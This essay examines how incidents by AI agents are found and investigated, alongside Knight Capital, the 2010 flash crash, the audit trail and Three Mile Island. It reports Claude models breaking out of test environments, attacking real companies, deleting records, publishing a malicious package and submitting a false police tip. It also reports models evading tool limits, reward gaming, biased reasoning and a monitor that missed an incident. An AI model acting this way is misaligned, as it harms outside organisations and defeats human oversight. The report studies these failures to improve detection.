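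GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so it might have tried to protect other agents in its analysis. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but are not confident they would have detected any. They could have reduced this risk by repeating key parts of the analysis with another company's model, but OpenAI would have had to let them use its transcripts that way.

The models did best where a person or a program could verify the answer. If an analysis agent names the tool call behind a message, a reader can confirm it from the text of the call. A reader can also check whether a deciphered script makes sense as a program. There is no comparable way to check a statement about why hundreds of agents behaved as they did. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though they are less confident about this incident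 than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

Alex Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic, has described a related problem, in which AI used to investigate live faults confuses correlation with cause. This could easily have happened when the quality of Claude's answers declined in August 2025. A model that looked for whatever had changed when complaints jumped would have found the load-balancing change, which did make matters worse, but could have missed the older routing fault. Engineers who accepted that explanation could have reversed the change, seen complaints fall, and left the routing fault in place.

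## Incidents that Anthropic found weeks or months later

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Over the next eleven weeks it found four break-ins, the oldest from January, and some less serious cases. Anthropic already had the transcripts, but nobody had read them to look for this kind of behavior.

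### The first search

On 23 July, Anthropic's staff began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. They found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations before they knew whether Claude had harmed anyone. By the next day they had identified three break-ins. The review covered 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

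All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The outside company Irregular built the exercises. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected to the internet.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records, which the July report did not mention.
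- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 machines had already run it. Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

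The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. This affects repair as well as detection, because a company that doesn't know someone has copied its passwords has no reason to change them.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so some of the evidence had been in storage for roughly three months before a search that took about a day found it. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually stated in its reasoning, in plain English, that the system it was attacking was real.

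### The incident that the first search missed

In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had found no way to abort its task and had gone on to break into outside systems.

Anthropic says it had relied on an AI-driven search to find the relevant transcripts quickly. The January run wasn't among the 141,006 runs, so reading those more carefully would not have found it. Its record survived only because Anthropic kept its evaluation transcripts for more than half a year. Under the 30-day retention default that Ezell and colleagues describe, it would have been deleted by early March.

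Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all the work of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training runs, the logs of helper agents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The wider search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

### How a staged search works

Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, and having a capable model read them all would be expensive. Anthropic therefore searched in stages, applying a cheap test to every transcript and a more careful one to those it flagged. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed.

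Suppose that *K* of *N* transcripts contain an incident. Each stage catches a share *r* of the incidents that reach it and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless transcripts. After two stages,

$$\text{incidents found} = K\,r_1 r_2 \qquad\qquad \text{false alarms} = (N-K)\,f_1 f_2$$

The numbers below are invented. The first stage catches 95% of incidents and wrongly flags 2% of harmless transcripts. The second catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

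| | Incidents | Harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 20 | 100 million |
| After the first stage | 19 | 2 million |
| After the second stage | 17 | 2,000 |

Staff would have to read about 2,000 transcripts to find 17 incidents. At ten minutes each, that is more than eight weeks of full-time work for one person. A stricter second stage that wrongly flagged only one transcript in ten thousand would reduce the false alarms to 200, but if it caught only 60% of the incidents that reached it, the search would find 11 incidents instead of 17. Improving the second stage would not recover the incident that the first stage missed.

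Anthropic's wide search found all four known break-ins again, but this is only weak evidence that the search was reliable. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and the designers of Anthropic's search already knew what those four looked like. The search is good evidence that serious break-ins were rare in these transcripts, but it can't establish that there were only four.

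### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes less serious behaviour on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of its web-reading tool. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. It does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can verify very little.

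The Philadelphia police have given their own account of one case. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, it submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a police website, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

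The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It had never reached the homicide investigators. Both organisations had therefore stored a record of the event for more than two months without noticing it, and a spam filter prevented any harm. The police have not explained why the tip was marked as spam.

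| Incident | Action | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with the fictional target's name | No separate date; the earliest of the first three incidents are from April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | No separate date | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Research model breaks into an application | No separate date | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
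| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Other actions on real websites | No dates given | During the review that began in July | By 9 October for the government agencies | 9 October |

Anthropic sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July, but it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report three days later.

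The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Of the 81 days, 72 passed before Anthropic discovered the tip and another nine before the call to the police. The nine days are hard to justify for a single form with a known recipient, but the police's complaint is mostly about detection.

Haiku sent the tip five days before the July search began, but Anthropic didn't find it until late September. One likely reason is that the first two searches were for models that had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. Haiku was supposed to use the web, so signs of internet access in its transcript would not have distinguished its run from thousands of harmless ones.

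### Keeping a transcript and monitoring it

Storing transcripts lets people reconstruct an incident later, but does not by itself help them discover it sooner. Monitoring means that a person or a program reads the transcript during the run, or soon afterwards, and alerts somebody who can act on it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that its monitoring of internal agents had missed evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the runs had ended. The four break-ins involved seven runs. If Anthropic had sampled 5% of its runs at random (a hypothetical figure), the chance of picking at least one of the seven would have been about 30%, and the automated review would still have had to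 detect the break-in.

Crane's database was gone in nine seconds, but these incidents were slow enough that live monitoring could have made a difference. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at around its 30th action and published its package at about its 1,400th, out of 1,881. If the actions were evenly spaced, someone had at least seven hours between those two points to stop it.

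Problems detected earlier can be easier to reverse, as one of Anthropic's training runs shows. In February 2026, staff saw that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to game its rewards. They went back to a checkpoint from before the behavior began and lost three days of training. Nobody outside the company was affected. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

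Anthropic has since deployed a monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the monitor detects either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside evaluators to confirm that the environment is sealed before each evaluation and to monitor each run continuously.

In Anthropic's own tests, the new live monitors reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the break-ins, and the safeguards on its released models would have blocked most of them. New monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run were less dependable and missed the Mythos 5 incident. Like OpenAI's test of its monitoring, these tests all used incidents the company already understood. Anthropic seems unwilling to rely on the results yet. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі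 штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that in October the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can monitor and control its agents.

### Why Anthropic revised its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself is disposed to act in ways its developers don't want. Anthropic argued that Claude mistook the real systems for part of the exercise because it had been told it was in a simulation. The evidence for this was largely Claude's own reasoning, in which it repeatedly called the internet simulated.

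By September, Anthropic had concluded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed," because those claims rested only on what Claude said it believed. It attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

Several experiments with Mythos 5 led to the change. In one, staff showed the tool-call results from the incident one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's output had clearly stated this after about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about being in the middle of a long run led it to interpret the same evidence differently.

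Staff also edited the transcript and reran the model from the edited point, a method called resampling. They added signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model admitted that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. This suggests that a mistaken belief was not driving the behaviour, because weakening the belief should have reduced it.

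The July explanation was partly right, because what the models believed did affect what they did. When staff inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. Opus 4.7 also became much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But Mythos 5 needed far more evidence to stop than it should have.

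Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two tendencies, which it calls recklessness and biased reasoning. In biased reasoning, the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was consciously lying, and no single root cause in the model's training.

Resampling also weakened the July report's evidence that more advanced models might behave better. Anthropic had cautiously drawn that inference because the research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop once it realised its target was real. When staff reran that transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

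These experiments also have weaknesses. In the longer reruns, another Claude model invented the replies from outside systems. AI graders classified most of the results, and there were too many for staff to check them all. Anthropic says that in practice it still trusts a model's stated reasoning and its answers to questions more than the newer methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting that kind of evidence. This is defensible as long as investigators also compare the stated reasoning with what the model did.

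The monitor that missed Mythos 5 made the same mistake as the July analysis. It accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and concluded that no real harm was occurring. A monitor that used the tool call results as evidence and treated the model's commentary as a claim to be tested would have had a better chance of catching the incident.

Anthropic published its first report six days after finding the incidents and corrected the diagnosis 41 days after that. The organisations affected needed to know quickly what Claude had done to their systems, but they could have waited to learn why. METR has since agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI had not given METR that kind of access in August.

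### Reporting deadlines that start with discovery

Three laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the authorities. In the EU's AI Act, Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones.

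| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed starting point in the Act | In force since August 2025 |
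| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident; for the 24-hour limit, the risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, for reporting serious incidents under Article 55. The time runs from when a developer learns that its model was involved.

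Probably none of Anthropic's incidents would count under the two state laws. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's amended law is similar. Reports under all three laws go to public authorities, so even if a break-in were reportable, the laws would not require the developer to tell the company whose database the model had entered.

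Such deadlines could have achieved little in the case of the false tip. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied and had required a report to the police, they would have heard by 1 October instead of 7 October, after a wait of 75 days rather than 81. California's 15-day limit would have changed nothing, since Anthropic took nine days.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can even discourage a developer from looking, because a developer that doesn't search its old transcripts will have nothing to report. Anthropic's searches were voluntary, and they brought it bad publicity and a public rebuke from a police department. To make discovery happen sooner, a law would have to set a deadline for reviewing transcripts. If Anthropic had been required to review every evaluation transcript within a week of the run, it could have found the tip by 25 July, provided that reviewers were looking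 for more than break-ins.

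## Automated trading: Knight Capital and the 2010 flash crash

US stockbrokers let programs trade shares without a person approving each order long before AI agents existed. On 6 May 2010, such programs contributed to the flash crash, in which prices across the US markets fell sharply within minutes and then largely recovered. On 1 August 2012, a program at the broker Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can require exchanges and brokers to hand over their records, whereas METR and Redwood Research could only request records from OpenAI.

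### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The main source is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, received "parent" orders and, for each one, sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues.

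Until 2003 Knight used a SMARS feature called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. If switched on after that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders without limit.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code to replace an old feature, Power Peg, and reused that feature's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. It installed the new code in stages starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

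The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A reader would have had to recognise the name of a feature unused for nine years, but that name identified the old code. Nobody used the emails to diagnose the fault after the market opened.

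Seven servers handled the day's orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of child orders and bought or sold more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It did this in over 4 million executions, almost 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million.

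Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, in an account that temporarily held trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. But the account received trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits on them, generated no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight therefore spent nearly all of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and stopping it, while losing an average of about $10 million a minute.

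### How the rollback spread the fault

Knight's technology staff tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. One attempt was a rollback:

1. Orders for the new program were arriving with the flag set to "yes".
2. On seven servers the new code read the flag and handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the old code read the same flag and started Power Peg.
3. Staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers.
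4. Orders kept arriving with the flag still set.
5. The seven servers now had only the old code to read the flag, so they started Power Peg too.

If the servers shared the orders equally (the SEC gives no figures), this made new orders eight times as likely to trigger the fault.

Staff presumably suspected the new code because the trouble began on the first day it handled live orders. Undoing the most recent change is often sensible, and it worked for OpenAI with GPT-4o, but Knight's only faulty server was the one that had missed the change. The rollback also restored the old software without restoring the old meaning of the flag, which other systems were still attaching to orders. Uninstalling the new code would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped accepting flagged orders.

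A list of the software version on each server would have shown which server was different. Staff could also have disconnected SMARS from the market without knowing the cause, much as nuclear operators now respond to symptoms before they have a diagnosis. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do this, and the SEC concluded that it needed one.

### Limits that need no diagnosis

A pre-trade limit is an automatic check that blocks an order before it reaches the market. The SEC's market access rule had required such limits since July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure. The rule requires brokers to have controls to block orders that would take the firm past a set capital limit, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates.

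Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the positions appeared, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. If unwanted positions grow at a steady rate *g*, a working limit *L* halts trading after

$$t_{\text{halt}} = \frac{L}{g}, \qquad g \approx \frac{\$6.65\text{ billion}}{2{,}700\text{ seconds}} \approx \$2.5\text{ million per second}$$

The $2 million limit would have stopped SMARS in about a second. A firm-wide limit would have to be much higher, but even one of $100 million would have stopped it in about 40 seconds. The true times would probably have been somewhat longer, because the positions presumably grew more slowly before the rollback. Comparing the shares SMARS was ordering with the shares customers had asked for would have exposed the fault at least as fast.

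Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It had reason to extend this protection after October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could send erroneous orders. Its compliance reviews were similarly limited. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, but did not assess what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

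### Why the flash crash took months to explain

*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) summarises the official findings on the flash crash as naming "no one culprit". Bart Chilton was a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Economic news from Europe had made the markets nervous, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. One institutional firm then used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth more than $4 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index.

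According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If *V*ₜ is the number of contracts traded in minute *t*, its sales in the next minute were

$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,V_t$$

Volume rises in a panic, so the program would sell faster as the panic grew. Traders who quickly resell the same contracts to one another also add to volume, so high volume does not mean that buyers are plentiful. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the disruption to other venues within minutes.

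A circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. During the 2010 flash crash, the futures exchange's circuit breaker stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The halt did not depend on knowing who was selling or why. A circuit breaker would have been less useful against Knight, whose trades were spread over 154 stocks. Knight accounted for over a fifth of the trading and contributed to a price move of more than 5% in only 75 of them. A limit on Knight's own positions would have applied to its combined positions in all 154.

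Explaining the crash took much longer. The SEC and the CFTC released a preliminary report after 12 days, but their final findings came on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, described staff as "scouring the data, interviewing market participants and reconstructing the events" (quoted by ThinkAdvisor, 2010). She added that the report confirmed the importance of measures the SEC had already taken, without waiting for a full diagnosis.

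One obstacle, described in the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), was that no single set of records covered the whole market. Brokers supplied details of completed trades through the electronic blue sheets system, which omitted orders that they had changed, passed on or cancelled. A separate audit trail recorded orders for Nasdaq stocks, and another covered options. To combine these sources, staff had to convert them to one format and find a field that appeared in both records of the same order. Sometimes there was none, or it was too imprecise to match the records. The SEC calls the process cumbersome and prone to error. Matching cannot account for all of the 147 days, since staff also had to interview traders and weigh several possible causes.

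### How the Consolidated Audit Trail links an order

On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of all orders, now called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC (2010) listed market reconstructions among the record's purposes. Exchanges and brokers report when they receive an order, send it to another firm, change it, cancel it or execute it. The invented example below traces an order to buy shares.

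| Event | Reported by | Identifiers in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the order from a customer | Broker A | A17 |
| Sends the order to broker B | Broker A | A17, R40 |
| Receives the order | Broker B | R40, B92 |
| Sends the order to an exchange | Broker B | B92, R71 |
| Receives the order | Exchange | R71, X08 |
| Executes the order | Exchange | X08 |

Each record shares an identifier with the next. The CAT's software follows this chain and gives all six records one common identifier, so the firms don't have to agree on a number in advance. A customer code also lets regulators follow the same customer across several brokers. Both firms report each hand-off, which exposes missing records. If broker B mistypes R40, the chain splits in two until someone corrects the error.

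Timestamps put unconnected events in order, provided that the firms' clocks agree. A rule that the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, with one second allowed for clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) adds that firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for three years. If every clock is within *ε* of the true time, investigators can be sure that event 1 at one firm preceded event 2 at another only if

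$$t_2 - t_1 > 2\varepsilon$$

With *ε* at 50 milliseconds, two timestamps must differ by more than a tenth of a second to show which event came first. Knight averaged almost 150 executions in that time. Investigators can use the identifiers to order some events whose timestamps are too close, because broker B cannot have received an order before broker A sent it.

The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) sets out the current timetable for linked records. Firms' reports go through a first check by noon on the next trading day, and regulators receive the corrected and linked records on the sixth trading day after the trades. Linked records of the flash crash, which happened on a Thursday, would have been ready on Friday of the following week. For a major event, regulators can ask for provisional links, which could have been ready by 9 p.m. on Monday.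 Regulators would still have had to work out the causes, but they could have started with a usable sequence of events.

### What the audit trail costs

The SEC adopted the rule that created the CAT on 11 July 2012, three weeks before Knight's failure. It approved the detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported that the system was fully in place in July 2024, 14 years after the flash crash. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reports that building it cost over $500 million.

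The SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $56 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 came to more than $248 million. The plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT collected 154 trillion in 2024. After several rounds of cuts, the exchanges approved a budget of about $156 million for 2026.

Some of those cuts reduced what the CAT can do. Since March 2026 its operators may delete most data after three years instead of six. They also no longer produce provisional links every day, which saves $2–3 million a year. Schiffrin, a critic quoted in FTF News, predicts "death by a thousand cuts". The change to provisional links barely hinders reconstructing a crash, because regulators know about a crash at once and, if they ask promptly, can usually get the links by 9 p.m. on the second trading day after it. The shorter retention period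 is a more serious problem for investigating misconduct that nobody notices for years.

Privacy was the other main objection. The head of the American Securities Association, a trade group that has led opposition to the CAT's data collection, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", open to hackers and to government surveillance without a warrant. The SEC gradually allowed the exchanges to stop collecting social security numbers, names, addresses and birth dates, and in January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent. Regulators can still follow a customer's code through the market, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is.

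In 2025 an appeals court struck down the order that determined who paid for the CAT. The SEC issued a new funding order in March 2026, and the American Securities Association challenged that as well. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all. In February the judge put that lawsuit on hold until July 2026.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and run the CAT itself with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that brokers and exchanges would still submit substantially the same information. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so the existing arrangement remains in force for now. The American Securities Association welcomed the proposal, but it does little to address the fear of surveillance, and less than removing people's names did, because the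 government would own the database.

### What carries over to AI agents

Chained identifiers would suit agents that work across several companies. Suppose a shop's agent asks a payment company for a refund, and the payment company's agent instructs a bank. If each company records the identifier it received and the one it passed on, an investigator can trace a wrong refund back to the shop without any company sharing a whole transcript. The clock tolerance calculation applies unchanged. Companies can also keep customers' names out of the linked records, as the CAT now does.

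Identifiers would have helped less in the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents there used stolen credentials and another company's sandbox, and they had no reason to identify themselves honestly. A program outside the agents' control would have to add the identifier to every outgoing request, and agents that escaped their environment would also bypass that program.

Pre-trade limits can also work for AI agents when the harm comes from many repeated actions. A shop could stop its agent once refunds exceed a daily total, just as Knight could have used a limit to stop SMARS. But the limit has to be in a unit that reflects the harm. Money and share counts work for almost any trade, but a cap on the number of deletions would have allowed the single request that destroyed PocketOS's database. A single action that destructive needs a delay or a second person's approval.

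The consolidated audit trail (CAT) is much harder to copy for AI agents. It relies on a regulator that can compel every broker and exchange in the market to report, and on a short list of standard events. The companies an agent deals with may be in different industries and countries, with no common regulator. A tool call can be almost anything, and two companies may describe the same one differently. Even with authority over the whole market and standard order types, the SEC and the exchanges took 12 years to finish the CAT after the SEC adopted the rule.

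Market-wide circuit breakers also depend on a central point of control. An exchange can halt trading in a contract because the orders pass through its systems. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is the company that serves the model, which can cut off every agent that uses the model. Nobody has that power over an open-weight model, because each operator can run a separate copy.

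## Three Mile Island and acting before the cause is known

A circuit breaker can halt trading in a crash without anyone knowing the cause, because the halt itself prevents further losses. A nuclear reactor is harder to make safe. Its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so somebody has to keep it covered with water. On 28 March 1979, the operators of the second reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency water supply for about three hours because they thought the reactor had too much water. It had too little, and part of the core melted. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ranks this as the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, although the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on health.

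### A light that showed the command

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, investigated for six months and took more than 150 depositions. The accident began just after 4 a.m., when the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the water around the core heated up and expanded. As designed, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds.

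The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed, though the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Water and steam escaped through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. The level was rising, partly because steam forming around the core pushed water into the tank. They had been trained not to let the system fill completely, since that makes the pressure hard to control.

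| Time since the first pump stopped | What happened | How the operators understood it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve fails to close | The valve has closed |
| 2 minutes | Pressure drops sharply, and emergency pumps start injecting 1,000 gallons a minute | The rising level means there is plenty of water |
| 4½ minutes | Operators cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute | The system is nearly full |
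| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor begins to boil | The level is still rising, so the system is still full |
| 10 minutes | An alarm reports water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building | Nobody knows where it comes from |
| 1 hour 13 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes | Operators switch off the main coolant pumps, which are shaking because they are pumping steam | The shaking could damage the pumps |
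| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak | Their reason is disputed |

The operators had evidence that the light was wrong. An emergency procedure warned that a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve meant the valve was open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of about 230°F, and recorded temperatures reached 285°F. But a small leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F for so long that a high reading seemed normal, and Zewe expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened.

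The President's Commission found that the core would have survived if the operators had left the injection running, even with the valve open. The operators could therefore have prevented the damage without knowing that the valve was open.

### The alarms and the late printer

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, said afterwards, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit. The firm that designed the control room had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem.

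A computer printed the alarms in order, but it fell more than two hours behind. If alarms arrive at a steady rate *a* and the printer handles them at a lower rate *b*, then a message printed at time *t* is late by

$$L = t\left(1 - \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

If alarms arrive three times as fast as the printer can type them, then after three hours the operators will be reading about the plant's condition two hours earlier. People who read any log from the oldest entry forward will fall behind in the same way when entries arrive faster than they can read them.

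Part of the printed record is also missing. The President's Commission says the printer jammed and lost valuable information. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says an operator deleted the queued alarms to clear an hour's backlog, destroying almost all the data from a 90-minute period that included the severe core damage. The two accounts may describe different moments, or an operator could have cleared the queue because of a jam. The Commission's account is better supported because the Commission questioned the people involved. NIRS may still be right about the deletion, but it overstates the loss if "data" means more than the alarm log.

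Much of the other data survived by luck. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, had installed a special recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it. The NRC did not require such a recorder. Even so, investigators had no direct record of the relief valve's position and had to infer it from the drain-pipe alarms and from pressure and temperature readings.

Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) gave other plants a preliminary chronology of the first 16 hours. That was fast compared with the 147 days regulators spent on the flash crash, but during the emergency the NRC took about two days to recognise how serious the damage was.

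Nobody established why the operators closed the backup valve. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor from the next shift suggested it. He also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. If the second version is right, they stopped the leak without a diagnosis. Closing the valve did not replace the water already lost, and the core was still partly uncovered, but the operators waited almost another hour before restoring full injection.

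### Procedures that start from symptoms

The plant's emergency procedures were event-based. Each dealt with a particular accident, such as a leak or a loss of feedwater, so operators had to identify the accident before they knew which instructions to follow. A crew that misdiagnosed the accident would follow the wrong procedure, and a crew facing two faults at once might have no procedure that fit.

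Symptom-based procedures instead direct operators to protect a few critical safety functions, whatever has gone wrong. Westinghouse's *Procedures Development and Maintenance* dates the first revision of the reactor maker's emergency response guidelines to 1983. The guidelines use six functions, listed here in order of priority.

| Function | What operators must maintain |
|---|---|
| Subcriticality | The chain reaction stays shut down |
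| Core cooling | Water removes heat from the fuel |
| Heat sink | The steam generators can carry that heat away |
| Integrity | Pressure and sudden cooling don't crack the reactor vessel |
| Containment | The building keeps radioactive material inside |
| Inventory | The cooling system holds the right amount of water |

Each function has a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings that ends in a colour. Green means the function is satisfied, and yellow, orange and red mark increasingly serious problems. Operators deal with any red condition first. If two functions are red, they start with the higher-ranked one. The trees were originally on paper, and Westinghouse later designed a computer display for them.

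Suppose that thermometers just above the core read more than 1,200°F. In the standard Westinghouse guidelines, core cooling is then red, and the response runs roughly as follows:

1. The crew leaves the procedure it was following, unless subcriticality is also red.
2. It restores the injection of water, checking that the pumps are running, that the valves are open and that water is actually flowing.
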